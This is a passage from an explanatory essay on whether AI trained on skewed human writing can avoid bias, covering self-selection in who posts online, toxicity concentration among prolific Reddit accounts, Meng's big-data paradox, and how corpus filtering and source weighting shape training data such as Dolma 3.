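# Whether AI trained on biased human expression can avoid bias and discrimination

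## The argument and the kinds of bias it concerns

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images or other media. They learn to do this from very large collections of material that people made for other purposes, such as web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and captioned photographs. People now use the models to answer questions, draft documents and sort job applications. The models may also learn human prejudices from this material, and researchers have argued for years about whether training can remove those prejudices.

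One argument holds that AI trained on human expression cannot avoid bias because the material is skewed before training begins. In April 2026, the historian Ada Palmer and the computer security writer Bruce Schneier raised a recent form of this concern in *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, pointing out how little of human language reaches a model. Large language models learn from writing and from the scripted speech of film and television, but get very little of the unscripted talk that makes up most of what people say. Online writing is also harsher than conversation, an effect that psychologists call online disinhibition, and it can preserve a forum quarrel without the phone call that ended it. Palmer and Schneier write that chatbots therefore "see humankind at our cruelest", and they think this shapes even the stiff politeness with which chatbots avoid cruelty.

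Their best example is Cicero, the Roman statesman and orator, who wrote about 10 percent of all surviving Latin but 70 percent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". He used the word at 21 times the rate of everybody else, which makes it three times as frequent in surviving Latin as it would be without him. Anyone who judged Roman concerns by counting this word would mostly be measuring Cicero's own concerns.

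The example doesn't quite fit, though, because Cicero's work survives on account of how much he wrote and how highly later copyists valued it, not because it was extreme or cruel. Surviving Latin can mislead us about what Romans cared about, but the claim that the web makes people seem angrier than they are needs its own evidence.

The point about speech also needs some qualification. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under European law, lists more than a million hours of audio, some of it conversational. OpenAI describes this audio as publicly available, which suggests podcasts more than private conversations. The company also trains on some of its users' chats, which are private and informal but are with a machine rather than another person.

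Set out in steps, the full argument runs like this:

1. People who express their views in public differ from people who keep quiet.
2. A training corpus, the material from which a model learns, contains what people expressed and not what they thought.
3. A model learns the distribution of its corpus: which statements occur in it, and how often.
4. Later corrections cannot fully undo what the model has learned.
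5. So nobody can remove the bias from such a model.

Palmer and Schneier do not claim that correction must fall short. They say they do not know the best solution, and they suggest that developers find a way to train on informal speech, which would repair the corpus. Others do defend the claim, including the linguist Philip Resnik (2025). In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, he restricts it to models as developers now design them.

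*Rational Silence and False Polarization* (Sarkar and Hadfield, 2024) formalizes the idea that people who speak publicly differ from those who stay silent. It uses a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of people who choose their actions by the payoff they expect. Each user of a platform has a fixed opinion and decides how forcefully to express it, or whether to say nothing. Speaking becomes more rewarding when a user's own side talks forcefully and less rewarding when the other side does. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course, people with extreme opinions speak forcefully and moderates tend to stay silent, so the population looks more polarized than it is. Sarkar and Hadfield add that AI models could end up similarly unrepresentative if they learn from internet data. Their result is a derivation backed by simulations, so it explains how silence could skew a corpus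 but not how much it does.

Each premise could be false or only partly true, and the sections below assess them in turn. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "remove" could mean that no test can find any trace of bias, or that the remaining bias no longer keeps anyone from getting a job or a loan. The argument could succeed on the first, stricter reading but fail on the second.

### From corpus to chatbot

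A *training corpus* is the body of text or images from which a model learns. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to its public summary, GPT-5.5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. Outsiders can seldom inspect a training corpus. The AI Accountability Lab found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider names the websites it crawls. The makers of the Olmo 3 family of models, however, published the data for every stage of training, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. Its main corpus contains about 6 trillion tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that reused this corpus, reports that it is about 76 percent crawled web pages, 14 percent scientific PDFs, 7 percent computer code and 0.04 percent Wikipedia.

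*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole corpus. If a phrase continues with "she" in seven cases out of ten, and nothing else in the text helps to tell the cases apart, the model scores best by giving "she" a probability of 0.7. In this sense, the model learns the distribution of the corpus. Predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned how multiplication works. Similarly, a model that predicts the next post in a political thread has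 to learn what people in such threads tend to say.

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which has not yet been trained in how to behave. It continues whatever document it is given. Given the start of a speech by Barack Obama, it writes more of the speech, and given a forum quarrel, it writes more of the quarrel. A base model can therefore write in many voices, and the text it is given largely determines which one it uses. This complicates the argument from skewed sources, because a model can learn its corpus faithfully and still produce calm, moderate prose whenever the context calls for it.

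*Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers show the model example dialogues. They may also have people rate its answers, train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict the ratings, and then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers use written principles for part of this work. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of pretraining, including two short follow-up stages, and about 9 days of post-training. But the length of a training stage is a poor measure of its influence. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines one character from the many that the base model can already imitate, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior this explains. If they are right, the assistant still relies on what the base model learned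 from the corpus, which would support the argument that corrections are incomplete.

### Four things called bias

"Bias" has several meanings, but the argument from a lopsided corpus to biased models treats them as one. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, describes how a statistical term for the gap between an expected value and a true one came to cover prejudice as well. Resnik looked for a consensus definition in work on AI and found none. Four meanings are relevant to the argument.

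*Sampling skew* is a difference between the views in a corpus and the views in the population. According to Aeon's *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge*, English makes up 44 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 300 billion web pages. About 7.5 percent of the world's people speak Hindi, but its share of the archive is much smaller. Opinions that people voice only in Hindi are therefore underrepresented in training data drawn from the archive.

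A *stereotype association* is a learned link between a social group and a trait or role. Resnik's example is the word "nurse", which occurs far more often near "hospital" than near "theater", and far more often in sentences with "she" or "her" than with male pronouns. The link to hospitals comes from what a nurse is, while the link to women comes from how society happens to divide up work. Next-word prediction cannot distinguish these two kinds of link.

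*Opinion skew* is a model's tendency to express some groups' views more than others'. Suppose 60 percent of a country's people favor a change in its abortion law and 40 percent oppose it. A model whose answers favor the change 95 times out of 100 has an opinion skew, even if each answer is courteous and well reasoned.

*Discrimination* means treating people worse, or producing worse outcomes for them, because of the group they belong to or a stand-in for it, such as a postcode. A lender's model discriminates if it rejects an application under a typically Black American name but approves an identical one under a typically white name.

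*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats the unequal distribution of money and opportunity as a direct consequence of bias in how models represent groups, such as stereotypes. This seems to overstate the connection. A system can fail a group because its training data included too few examples, with no stereotype involved, and a model can have learned a stereotype but be used for a task where it never affects anyone's prospects.

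A corpus can be free of sampling bias and still contain prejudice. If every adult in a society wrote exactly one page and a crawler collected every page, the corpus would have no sampling skew. But if 70 percent of the writers believed that women make poor engineers, the corpus would contain that belief in the same proportion, and a model that learned the corpus well would learn the belief too. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this historical bias and stress that it exists even under perfect sampling. Their real example is an image search for "CEO". Women ran 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results showing 5 percent women would have matched the facts, but Google changed its results to show a higher proportion. Better sampling cannot settle whether Google was right, because the dispute is over what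 the results ought to show.

Sampling skew can also make a corpus less prejudiced than the society it comes from, if the least prejudiced people write the most. A developer who corrected that skew would make the model more prejudiced. Anyone who argues that skewed authorship leads to discrimination therefore has to show which way the skew runs. Opinion skew can also arise when the corpus represents opinion accurately. Even if the text reflected the 60–40 split on abortion exactly, a model that always gave the most likely answer would express only the majority's view.

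Suresh and Guttag illustrate the practical consequences with a story about two colleagues. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, adds many more pictures of women, and sees the problem shrink. A co-worker tries the same remedy on a model that rates female job candidates as less suitable, but sees no improvement. More data helped the smile detector because it had been trained on too few pictures of women. The hiring model learned from people's ratings of earlier candidates, which were biased against women, so the added examples repeated the same bias.

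### The earlier argument about dominant views

The worry about skewed sources is older than Palmer and Schneier's essay. Its best-known statement is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which argues that a huge corpus is not necessarily diverse. The paper describes how some people's writing is left out at several stages before a model is trained. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to have internet access. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users in 2016 were men. Harassment drives some people off the large platforms, and the blogs where they gather instead attract fewer links, so crawlers are less likely to find them. Filters then remove more text. One well-known corpus excluded every page that contained any of about 400 listed words,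 most of them related to sex, and Bender and colleagues expected this to reduce the amount of writing by and for gay and transgender people.

Bender and colleagues concluded that each step favors the "hegemonic" viewpoint, the outlook of the groups that already dominate a society. This differs from a skew toward extremes, because dominant views are usually common and comfortable, and many people who hold them would count as moderates. The two accounts overlap on white supremacist and misogynistic views, which Bender and colleagues held were overrepresented in English-language training data relative to the population. They regarded these views as part of the dominant outlook, while Palmer and Schneier would more likely see them as the internet at its angriest. Bender and colleagues did not think the problem was beyond repair. They wanted developers to choose their data deliberately, seek out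 communities that the web under-represents, and collect no more than they could document.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that training data favors the language of elite groups, but it finds that the web is a broader sample of society than many smaller, hand-labeled datasets, some of which draw on news archives from the 1980s. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) predicts that dominant views will become more dominant as new models learn from the output of older ones.

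The two skews would affect a model differently. If angry people with extreme views supply too much of the corpus, an uncorrected model would probably lean toward hostility and extreme positions. If dominant groups supply too much of it, the model would probably lean toward those groups' opinions, though it could still sound moderate.

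## Who speaks up, and how far that skews the text

The worries about extreme voices and dominant groups both depend on *self-selection*. People decide whether to write, and those who do may differ from those who don't. This can skew a body of text even if nobody lies or is censored. A customer whose new kettle works has little reason to review it, while one whose kettle leaks has a good reason. Even if every review is true, a reader would overestimate how many kettles leak.

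### Why people keep quiet

When a subject is contested, people also consider how others will react. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that they avoid voicing opinions they believe to be unpopular. Their silence makes those opinions look rarer than they are, so others become more reluctant to voice them too. She called this the *spiral of silence*. Even a majority view could fade from public talk if the people who held it thought few others did.

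Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, discuss this theory alongside a more general one by the economist Timur Kuran. In Kuran's account, speakers weigh their material interest in the issue, the effect on their reputation, and their wish to be sincere. Suppose a shopkeeper opposes a popular plan to close her street to cars. The closure may reduce her trade and she dislikes pretending, but speaking against it may offend her customers. If their opinion of her matters most to her, she may keep quiet or even praise the plan, which would put the opposite of her view on the public record.

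In a spiral of silence, people withhold opinions that seem unpopular, so the remaining text should lean toward whatever they take to be the majority view. This skew is closer to the dominance Bender and colleagues feared than to the cruelty Palmer and Schneier describe. Kuran's account allows for this skew or for one toward the extremes, as in Sarkar and Hadfield's model, because people with passionate convictions gain more from being sincere and may put up with more disapproval. A pseudonym changes that trade-off by protecting the writer's reputation.

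There is some evidence that people's willingness to state an opinion depends on how popular they think it is. *Silence and Noise* (2026) compared social media users' private beliefs with what they were willing to express. Users who perceived little support for their opinion were more likely to stay silent, as were members of larger communities and people who seldom posted. Among users who did speak, those who perceived less support showed a wider gap between private belief and public statement. The study deliberately excluded people who publicly took the side opposite to their private belief, so it measures only how much the others strengthened or softened their opinions, not how many people misrepresent which side they are on. These findings are also associations, and people who seldom post may perceive little support because they have rarely tested it.

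### An experiment with silent users

Researchers who start from posts miss everyone who never posts. Oswald and colleagues avoided this by recruiting people first and then observing who commented. They enrolled 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit and randomly assigned them to six private forums there. For four weeks in June and July 2024, participants could discuss 20 political issues, and they were surveyed each week. In total, 331 participants wrote 5,819 comments, with an average of about 17 each and a maximum of 114. The other 189 wrote nothing. The researchers excluded those who had also ignored the weekly surveys from their analysis of silence.

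The researchers separately examined what predicted whether people wrote anything and how much they wrote. No demographic trait predicted silence. People were more likely to stay silent if they found the group toxic, polarized or disrespectful, or if they did not enjoy the discussions. But among people who had written at least once, those who saw the group as polarized, toxic and ignorant wrote more. Men and people with a strong interest in politics also wrote more. A hostile forum may therefore discourage some people from writing and lead others to write more.

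Causation could partly run the other way, since someone who argues every day will meet more hostility than someone who comments once. The discussions were also mild, with an average toxicity of 0.11 on an automated scale from 0 to 1. That was lower than the average for comments the same people wrote elsewhere on Reddit.

The experiment offers only indirect evidence about extremity. Among people who commented, those who thought their attitudes were further from the group's wrote more. This goes against a simple spiral of silence, in which people who feel outnumbered keep quiet. But being far from a group is different from being extreme. Most participants were liberal, so a mildly conservative participant could have been far from the group but near the middle of American opinion.

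In two of the forums, participants could earn $2 for every day on which they wrote a serious comment, up to $40. The payments spread the commenting more evenly, but only to a limited extent. Because the researchers considered the incentive strong, they took this as a sign that self-selection is hard to overcome. In two other forums, they reminded participants to stay civil, but this did not make participation any more equal. Besides fear of hostility, participants had other reasons for staying quiet. Some said they had nothing to add, and some felt intimidated by how sophisticated the discussion was. A corpus lacks the views of these people as well as those of people who are afraid.

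### How much a few people write

*The Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), a review by Oswald, Schulz and three colleagues, reports that across platforms, periods and cultures, a small and very active minority writes most of the political content, while most users only read it. According to Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, the reviewers warn that this can mislead observers about both how much opinions vary and which way the majority leans.

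Some of the most detailed figures come from Reddit. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and scored most of the English ones with Perspective, Google's tool for estimating toxicity. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) later reused the data in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. In this data, about 3.1 percent of accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment. These accounts wrote 33.3 percent of all comments, on average nearly 16 times as many per account as the rest.

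The 33.3 percent covers everything these accounts wrote, and less than 3 percent of that was toxic. Overall, 0.8 percent of comments on Reddit were toxic. A model trained on all the comments would learn mostly from civil text, much of it written by people who sometimes post toxic comments.

The label also applies to anyone who posted at least one toxic comment in 18 months, so heavy users are more likely to get it. Suppose every comment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic, whoever writes it. An account with 40 comments would have a 4 percent chance of getting the label, compared with 63 percent for an account with 1,000 comments. Kumar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much an account posted and toxic behavior, so activity is probably not the whole explanation. But they suggest that people who join more conversations have more chances to end up in a toxic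 one.

The 3.1 percent figure also depends on a strict definition. It counts accounts with a comment that Perspective scored above 0.9, which Lee and colleagues interpret as nine out of ten people finding it severely toxic. The share of accounts rose to 13.9 percent when they lowered the threshold to 0.8, and to 33.1 percent at 0.5, the loosest threshold they tried.

The loosest count is almost certainly too high. Kumar and colleagues hand-checked a sample of comments that passed the 0.5 threshold, from accounts that had never passed 0.9, and judged only 19 percent toxic. Their strict threshold undercounts, because they chose it to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss some abuse. The true share of accounts is probably between the two counts, but people would disagree about where because they disagree about what is toxic.

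Lee and colleagues also asked Americans to guess these numbers. On average, people thought that about 41 percent of accounts had posted something severely toxic. Their guess for how much of the site's content those accounts produced was much closer, at 40 percent compared with the actual 33 percent. They seem to have judged the amount of text fairly well but mistaken it for the number of people. Training a model to predict the next word can lead to a similar mistake, because it fits the model to how often something occurs in the text, regardless of how few people wrote it.

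### Whether heavy writers hold different views

Prolific writers skew the opinions in a corpus only if their own opinions differ from everyone else's. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used two large, nationally representative election surveys to find out who posts about politics. The surveys asked Americans to rate each party on a scale from cold to warm, and Törnberg measured polarization as the gap between the two ratings. On Facebook and Twitter (now X), the two platforms the surveys covered in enough detail, more polarized people posted more about politics. Political posting fell between 2020 and 2024, but the link with polarization remained.

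Because these surveys include people who never post, they are better evidence about self-selection than any count of posts. But they measure how people feel about parties, and a person can loathe the other party while holding moderate views on taxes or health care. A corpus of such people's posts would exaggerate partisan anger, but not necessarily how far apart Americans are on policy.

The political skew of a site's posts can also reverse within a few years. Törnberg estimates that in 2020, Democratic voters' share of Twitter posts exceeded Republican voters' share by about 45 percentage points. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead in posts, although Twitter's users overall still leaned slightly Democratic. Democrats kept visiting but posted far less. The estimates rest on rough conversions of survey answers into numbers of posts, but a swing of about 50 points is too large for that to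 explain.

Hostility follows a similar pattern, and it extends to other subjects. Mamakos and Finkel (2023), in *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, studied more than 6.3 million Reddit users. They classed a forum as partisan if its members came overwhelmingly from one political side, even if its topic was something like wrestling. In the average forum that was neither partisan nor political, users who also commented in partisan forums on one side were about 13 percent more toxic than users who never commented in partisan forums. Users who commented in partisan forums on both sides were about 26 percent more toxic. Left-leaning and right-leaning users hardly differed.

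Mamakos and Finkel's preferred explanation is self-selection, meaning that people who are generally uncivil are more likely to join political arguments. They also tested whether partisan forums teach people to be rude, by following users over time and checking whether their comments elsewhere grew more toxic as they took part in more partisan discussion. Partisan activity explained practically none of the change. This supports the claim that online politics makes the public look angrier than it is. *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen* (2023) examined politicians, journalists and partisan users on Twitter and Reddit, and found a related pattern. Among the partisan users, a more concentrated group wrote the negative political content than the neutral political content.

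### From people to posts

The share of a text that expresses a given view depends on how many people hold it, how likely they are to write, and how much they write when they do:

share of the text ∝ (share of people) × (chance of writing) × (amount written)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each view's actual share is its product divided by the sum of the products for all views. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 have strong views about a new road and 800 have mild ones. The rates below are invented but not unrealistic.

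| | Strong views | Mild views |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 |
| Chance of writing | 20% | 5% |
| Writers | 40 | 40 |
| Posts per writer | 4 | 1 |
| Posts | 160 | 40 |

The fifth of people with strong views write four-fifths of the posts. They are four times as likely to write, and those who do write post four times as often, so on average each contributes 16 times as much text as a person without strong views. That happens to be close to the gap between the two groups of Reddit accounts, which came entirely from how much each account wrote.

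Half of the town's writers have strong views, and they produce 80 percent of the posts. Sampling writers at random instead of posts would remove much of the skew, but not all of it. In *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations*, Yang, Hui and Menczer (2022) compared these two ways of sampling. They gathered about 60 million tweets by 3.5 million accounts around the 2018 American midterm elections, then drew one sample by tweet and another by account. In the sample drawn by tweet, more than 65 percent of the accounts had posted over 100 political tweets, compared with 12 percent or less in the other groups they studied. The hyperactive accounts were also more likely to share unreliable information and behave suspiciously, and some may not have belonged to real people. A training corpus built from whatever text is available resembles the sample drawn by tweet.

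The town's posts exaggerate how strongly people feel, but they don't necessarily favor either side. If supporters and opponents of the road are equally numerous and equally passionate, the posts will split evenly. If one side cares more, it will write a disproportionate share of them. Suppose the town is divided 500 to 500, but only 40 supporters have strong views, compared with 160 opponents. At the same rates of writing, supporters produce 55 posts and opponents 145. A reader would think that almost three-quarters of the town opposed the road.

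### Why more text is no cure

It is tempting to think that such distortions fade as a corpus grows. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why they usually don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the gap between the average opinion of the people who write and the average opinion of the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that writes. The correlation between writing and opinion across the whole population is ρ (rho), which is zero if people on all sides are equally likely to write. The standard deviation σ (sigma) measures how much opinions vary.

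To derive the formula, we give each person a score of 1 if they write and 0 if they don't. The writers' average opinion differs from everyone's average by the covariance between this score and opinion, divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a score that equals 1 for a fraction *f* of people is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by *f* gives the middle term. The derivation holds whatever people's reasons for writing, as long as they write what they think.

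Suppose a country is evenly split on some question, a tenth of its people write about it, and the correlation is 0.05, which most researchers would call tiny. The middle term is 3. With support scored as 1 and opposition as 0, the standard deviation is 0.5. The error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, so 57.5 percent of the writers are in favor. A small difference in how often each side writes is enough to produce this result: 11.5 percent of supporters write, and 8.5 percent of opponents.

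A random sample of about 44 people would typically be off by the same amount. Meng sets the error equal to that of a random sample and solves for the sample's size, which is roughly *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by ρ², or (1/9) × 400 here. Population size has almost no effect on the result, so in a country of 200 million people, 20 million writers would tell a researcher about as much about the average opinion as 44 people chosen at random. If half the population wrote and the correlation stayed the same, the equivalent sample would still be only 400. If the same people wrote more, *f* would not change.

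Meng also gives a version for people who contribute unequal amounts, which suits a corpus better. Here the correlation is between opinion and how much each person writes, and the middle term grows as output varies more among writers. In the town with the road, the correlation is 0.375, the middle term is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Their product, 0.6, is the gap between the 20 percent of people with strong views and the 80 percent of posts. The 200 posts are a worse guide to how many people feel strongly than the answer of a single resident picked at random.

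Nobody can calculate the correlation from the collected text alone, because the text contains nothing from the people who stayed silent. Calculating it requires an outside measurement of the truth, such as an election result or, during the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccination records. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with the official count of adults who had received at least one dose. The largest survey recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By late May 2021, it put the vaccinated share at 70 percent when the official figure was 53 (Harvard, 2021). A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high.

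A third survey, with only about 1,000 responses per round, was much more accurate. The polling company Ipsos had recruited its panel by mail from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. The survey's margin of error included the official figure in 10 rounds out of 11. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 percent on average, while one with 2,700 was off by 14 percent.

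Too few people without college degrees answered the Facebook survey, and they were less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of its error. But the Census Bureau adjusted its own survey for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points, which is a reason to doubt that reweighting the text in a corpus would undo its skew.

These surveys are a good warning against using a corpus to estimate what a population thinks on average. Developers also use text to teach a model which arguments exist and how their supporters defend them. For that, the model needs enough examples of each argument, but the number of examples need not match the number of people who agree. A larger corpus can therefore help even if its proportions are wrong. The wrong proportions become a problem if the model treats how often a view appears in the text as a sign of how common or reasonable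 it is.

### Hidden views and neutral text

People also hide views that would embarrass them, so a corpus can understate private prejudice. The 2016 American presidential election shows how a little reticence can distort a large dataset. In TechTarget's *The big data paradox, or why no one thought Trump would win*, Meng explains that large datasets masked people who planned to vote for Donald Trump but did not want to say so. In his paper, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Trump and reporting it in a large election survey. At that level, responses from 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400. If 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters answer and 1.05 percent of everyone else does, Trump appears to be losing a tied race by 47.5 to 52.5 percent.

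Admitting to racial prejudice carries far more stigma than admitting to a vote for a major candidate, so people may hide their prejudice much more than their vote. We can't tell from election surveys how much more. Anonymity also makes it easier to express socially undesirable views, as Lee and colleagues note. Someone who would never insult an ethnic group under their own name may do it under a pseudonym, so an anonymous forum could overstate a population's prejudice while a newspaper's opinion pages understate it.

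Both distortions can also occur in one corpus. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fiercely prejudiced, 280 are mildly prejudiced and 700 are not prejudiced. Half of the fiercely prejudiced people write four hateful posts each, which makes 40. Only 5 percent of the mildly prejudiced write one prejudiced post each, which makes 14. A tenth of the unprejudiced write two unprejudiced posts each on the same subject, which makes 140. About 28 percent of the posts express prejudice, close to the 30 percent of people who hold it. But the fiercely prejudiced, who are 2 percent of the people, write 21 percent of the posts. Posts expressing mild prejudice, which might be more likely to influence an ordinary hiring decision, make up only 7 percent of the corpus, although 28 percent of the people are mildly prejudiced.

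Much writing expresses no contested opinion. Yang and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys which found that even on Twitter, politics is not the main topic of conversation for voters. Oswald and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to discussions of work or leisure, such as conversations about films. People who explain how to descale a kettle also choose to write, but probably because they know about kettles, and there is little reason to expect their instructions to reveal a view on immigration. For text like this, the correlation between writing and political opinion may matter very little. Its effect on a whole model depends on how much of the training text is argument rather than instructions, science, code or stories.

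Neutral text can still contain stereotypes, such as the link between nurses and women, and persuading more moderates to write about politics would not remove them.

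## What enters a training corpus

How much of a corpus consists of argument depends on what developers collect and, even more, on what they discard. Dolma 3, the published corpus used to train the Olmo 3 models, is unusually well documented. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and trained on 3.15 billion of them, or about one in 80. Many of the others were copies. Developers filtered out the rest with rules and trained classifiers, and these filters remove some people's writing more than others'.

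### Crawling, language and duplicates

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Most of what it saves is not quarrelsome. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) grouped the pages in Common Crawl by how well other sites link to the website each page is on. About 70 percent of pages came from the two least connected groups, which consist of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. They include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The people behind these sites also chose to write, but mostly to attract customers.

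The archive is geographically lopsided. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, an influential English corpus filtered from a single month of Common Crawl. Servers in the United States hosted 51 percent of its pages. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 percent as many. A Nigerian newspaper may rent space on an American server, so the gaps in where pages were written are probably smaller.

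Ettinger and colleagues next ran a program that guesses the language of each document, and they kept only English. English makes up less than half of Common Crawl but practically all of Dolma 3's web text, so someone who writes only in Hindi is absent from it, however much they write. Developers can include other languages, and *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists multilingual collections among the training data of two other open models, Apertus and EuroLLM.

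Filtering can also exclude some English writing. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, programs that identify a text's language are unreliable for minority dialects, so filtering tends to remove text written in those dialects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, is often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open corpora.

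Ettinger and colleagues then removed duplicates, which cut the remaining web documents by three-quarters. They deleted exact copies, near-copies such as one article under two different page headers, and long passages that recurred across documents. A press release that a thousand sites reprinted now counts roughly once, so anyone whose words other people copy loses influence. This step doesn't reduce the influence of prolific writers, because it keeps all the comments of a person who posts a thousand different angry ones.

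### Blocklists and toxicity filters

Bender and colleagues worried about the list of mostly sexual banned words used to filter the C4 corpus. Dodge and colleagues measured the list's effect by comparing C4 with a version built without it. Filtering with the list removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

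Only 31 percent of a sample of deleted documents fell into groups with largely sexual content. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Researchers read a sample of the deleted pages and judged 22 percent of those that mentioned lesbian people, and 36 percent of those that mentioned gay people, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The filter list mostly caught what its makers intended on these pages, but it also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

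The effect on dialect was larger. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents that most resembled African American English and 32 percent of those that resembled the English of Hispanic Americans, compared with 6 percent for White Americans' English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07 percent of C4. The removal rate implies that its share before the blocklist was only about 0.11 percent, so the blocklist made an existing shortage worse. That earlier share may have been low because people seldom write web pages in the dialect, because an earlier filter removed them, or because the dialect detector, which learned from tweets, failed to recognize it in longer texts.

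Dolma 3's blocklist contains web addresses of spam and adult sites, so it does not exclude a page because of a single word. Other developers can still use word lists. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared C4's word list with a list of slurs and two trained classifiers, including the toxicity classifier that accompanied the original Dolma, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's list flagged 77 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The slur list flagged a slightly higher share of those that mentioned cisgender people. Of the flagged sentences that mentioned Central Americans, C4's list flagged 99 percent and Dolma's classifier flagged 8 percent.

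Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters may go wrong less often than this in general.

### What counts as quality

Developers also try to select well-written, informative pages. They usually train a classifier to distinguish examples they consider good from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that most resemble the good ones. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web text for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was only the top-scoring 10 percent of a collection that other filters had already cleaned.

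OpenAI selected training text for GPT-3 with a quality filter whose examples of good writing came from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and used it to score 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but the individual effects were modest. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were double, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. The school and neighborhood characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

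An article's subject affected its score much more. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. A filter like this removes personal writing and keeps political commentary if it sounds professional. The filter did not select for truth, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

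Newer filters use different examples. Those for Dolma 3 came largely from conversations with AI assistants and from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. But a document's style still affects whether it passes. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles and tested them on FineWeb-Edu, a filter meant to find educational pages. The change reversed the filter's decision for about 7 percent of the documents and let in text it would otherwise have excluded. A filter that responds to style would probably reject a crude insult more readily than a polished essay defending the same prejudice.

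### How developers weight the sources

The last step is to decide how much of each source to use. Reddit supplied 2.9 percent of the tokens in the original Dolma, according to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025). Dolma 3's main mixture has no separate Reddit source, although forum posts can still enter through the crawl.

| Source | Original Dolma | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.1% | 78.7% |
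| Academic documents | 2.3% | 14.5% |
| Code | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| Reddit | 2.9% | none |
| Books | 0.2% | none |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1% | 0.04% |

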